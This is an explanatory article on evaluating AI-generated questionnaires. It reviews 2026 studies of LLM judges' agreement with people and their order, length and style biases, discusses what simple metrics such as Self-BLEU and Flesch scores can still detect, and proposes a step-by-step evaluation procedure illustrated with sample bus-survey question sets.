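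LLMs sometimes agree more with non-experts than with experts, as they did in a study of 20 datasets that Oliva and colleagues cite. If a paper says that its judge "agrees with humans", readers also need to know whether those humans were experts.

Percentages can mislead as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

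*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models released by April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three possible verdicts (first, second and tie) were equally common. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may have handled ties badly. On questions with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 depending on the judge.

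Small models that run on an ordinary computer are cheap to run but may be poor judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores from two such models had Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. The two models' scores agreed more with each other than with the human ratings, so similar scores from a second judge aren't necessarily good evidence that the first is right.

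LLM judges still have a clear advantage when a text is fluent but wrong. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) found that, on Greek school exams, BERTScore gave a completely wrong maths answer 0.70, while an LLM judge gave it 0.

### Order, length and the judge's own style

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four LLM judges compare the summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

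The direction of this bias can vary even for the same model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly picked the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever text came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for 27. A researcher therefore can't correct the bias by looking up a model's usual preference.

Stronger models are often less affected by order bias. Norman and colleagues presented every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 came within one percentage point of that rate, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the team repeated the test, which shows that a very consistent judge can still be very biased. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that order bias occurred mostly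 when two texts were close in quality, which is when people are most likely to want a judge's opinion.

Letting the judge call a tie doesn't reliably help on its own. Zarei and colleagues got the best results when they also had the judge write an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, the two changes cut order-related disagreement by 44–65%, largely because the judge chose a winner less often. It called most pairs equal in both orders and picked the same winner both times for only 9–29% of pairs.

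The evidence on length bias is mixed. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the team held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure was 57%. But the longer summaries may have been more informative, and the study has no human ratings to check this. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used only one prompt. Anyone using a judge on questionnaires should test it for length bias on that task instead of relying on either result.

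Earlier research found that LLM judges tend to favour text written by the same model. Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign of this, but only one of their models was both a writer and a judge.

### Does complicated writing impress ChatGPT?

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, tested whether an LLM judge's scores are related to features that a readability formula can count. They used 99,277 articles from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research. Three ChatGPT models scored each article from 1 to 4 for research quality, using only its title and abstract.

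ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read, as measured by Flesch-Kincaid grade, in 23 of 34 subject areas. Experts did so in only nine areas, and tended to give harder abstracts lower scores in six, including education and politics. Abstracts with longer words tended to get higher scores from ChatGPT in 28 areas and from experts in 11. Abstract length had no consistent effect, though in clinical medicine ChatGPT gave shorter abstracts higher scores.

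The experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall used the average for each university department, which tends to weaken any correlation. They also used individual scores for 500 articles in each of six areas, but these were Thelwall's own estimates rather than the panels' decisions. In clinical medicine, the correlation with grade level was 0.33 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 for Thelwall's. Citation counts, which exist for each article, provide better support. In several medical and scientific subjects, citation counts had weaker and usually negative correlations with grade level.

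These results don't show that difficult wording causes higher scores, because complicated abstracts may describe better research. To test this, researchers could rewrite the same abstracts in simpler language and score both versions. They could do the same with survey questions. If a judge rated "How satisfied are you with the affordability of the bus?" above "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?", it would be favoring wording that more passengers might struggle with.

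### What the simple scores can still do

Simple scores that count words don't favor text for sounding impressive, so they are useful for narrow checks, as long as nobody treats them as measures of quality.

**Finding duplicates.** BLEU can find questions that share most of their wording, but a questionnaire's average score can be low even when it contains duplicates. Suppose two of ten questions are identical and the other eight share no four-word run with any other question. Self-BLEU-4 is only 0.20, although the two copies score 1.00 each. Listing the highest-scoring questions and reading them works better, but it won't catch rewordings such as Set B's two questions about ticket prices.

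Self-BLEU can help detect when a generator is filling in a template. Repeated wording can be useful within one questionnaire, but across unrelated topics it suggests a template. For example, a generator might write "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?" for one client, "How satisfied are you with the library hours?" for another and "How satisfied are you with the hospital food?" for a third. Self-BLEU-4 for these three questions is 0.68, which would be a reason to read more of the output.

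Simple scores can help detect changes in a model. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models behind their services without telling users. A survey company could run the same 50 prompts every month with the same settings and record question length, Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU. It would first need to run the same version several times to learn how much the scores normally vary. If Distinct-2 had always been between 0.80 and 0.84 and then fell to 0.65, something would have changed, though not necessarily for the worse. An LLM judge is less suitable because a change in its scores could come from a change in the judge itself.

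Simple scores are still useful for checking fixed requirements. A readability formula can show whether a text meets a stated grade limit, and overlap scores can show whether a generator has altered a question that must keep its tested wording. Oliva and colleagues likewise conclude that word-overlap metrics suit short, factual texts, especially when the output should closely match a reference.

The calculations show that the scores respond to these things, but the best cut-off for raising an alarm is a matter of judgement.

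### A procedure for studies that generate questionnaires

The following procedure is a proposal. Most of its steps have some evidence behind them, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State which quality each score is supposed to measure | Evidence that many papers don't. The remedy is judgement |
| 2. Fix text length, set size and tokenisation | Strong evidence that all three change the scores |
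| 3. Score human-written and deliberately damaged questionnaires too | Evidence from summaries and translation. The choice of damage is judgement |
| 4. Check each item for leading wording, double questions and overlapping options | Established survey guidance, though experts often disagree when they apply such checks |
| 5. Have people rate a random sample | Evidence that scores and ratings can disagree. The sample size is partly judgement |
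| 6. Report agreement | Strong evidence that it varies with the raters and the texts |

For a questionnaire, fixing the length should mean asking every generator for the same number of questions and reporting the average words per question, not cutting questions short.

Damaged text shows what a score can detect. Ito and colleagues describe a similar idea in the training of metrics, where developers use human-written texts as good examples and damaged copies as bad ones. Here is what happens to three scores when someone damages Set A:

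| Version of Set A | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-4 | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.84 | 89.4 |
| Routes question replaced with a copy of the fares question | 0.38 | 0.95 | 89.4 |
| "bus fares" changed to "unfair bus fares" | 0.44 | 0.76 | 86.7 |
| "bus fares" changed to "bus fares and seats" | 0.46 | 0.77 | 90.7 |
| "bus fares" changed to "parking fees" | 0.46 | 0.79 | 85.9 |
| Words of the fares question reversed | 0.42 | 0.56 | 89.4 |

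Both diversity scores get worse only when a question is duplicated. All three scores improve when a sound question is turned into a double-barreled one. If a study published a table like this, readers would find it hard to mistake Distinct-1 for a measure of question quality.

The item checks need someone to read the questions, and it helps to look for questions that repeat another as well. Here are the results for Set B:

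| Question | Leading | Double | Repeats another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that fares are unfairly high? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would you say tickets cost too much? | No | No | Yes |
| Is riding the bus cheap and pleasant? | No | Yes | Partly |

The checks detect the loaded word, the double question and the repetition, which the automatic scores did not. They also show that the word "cheap" makes the last question partly about price, so price comes up three times in Set B. Because Set B was written to contain these faults, the example illustrates the purpose of the checks but doesn't show how well they work in practice.

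Set B has no answer options to check. When options are number ranges, a program can check them exactly, because each range should start just after the previous one ends. The age options 41–50 and 45–60 fail because the second should start at 51. A person needs to check options written in words, such as "often" and "frequently".

Two people should check the items separately. An LLM could make a first pass, and *ErrEval*'s results suggest asking it about specific faults before asking for an overall rating. But GPT-4 missed many problems when it applied the QAS-99 checklist, so people should still check items in which an LLM finds no problems.

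If faults are rare, percent agreement makes the checkers look better than they are. Suppose two checkers each flag 10% of questions as leading and agree on 88% of all questions. They would agree on 82% by chance, so their kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

The people who rate the sample shouldn't know which generator wrote each questionnaire, and the paper should report who the raters were. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* had its raters respond to opposite statements, such as "The question is clear" and "The question is ambiguous", which helps identify people who agree with everything.

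If the study also uses an LLM judge, it should report the model version, the full prompt and how often swapping the order changed the verdict. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeated runs. The judge's agreement with people should be measured on questionnaires like those in the study, because a judge that agrees with people about chatbot answers may not agree with them about questionnaires.

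Finally, the sample has to be large enough to estimate the correlation precisely. If a score has a Pearson correlation of 0.30 with ratings of 50 questionnaires, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the score could be useless or fairly good. With 200 questionnaires, the interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.42.
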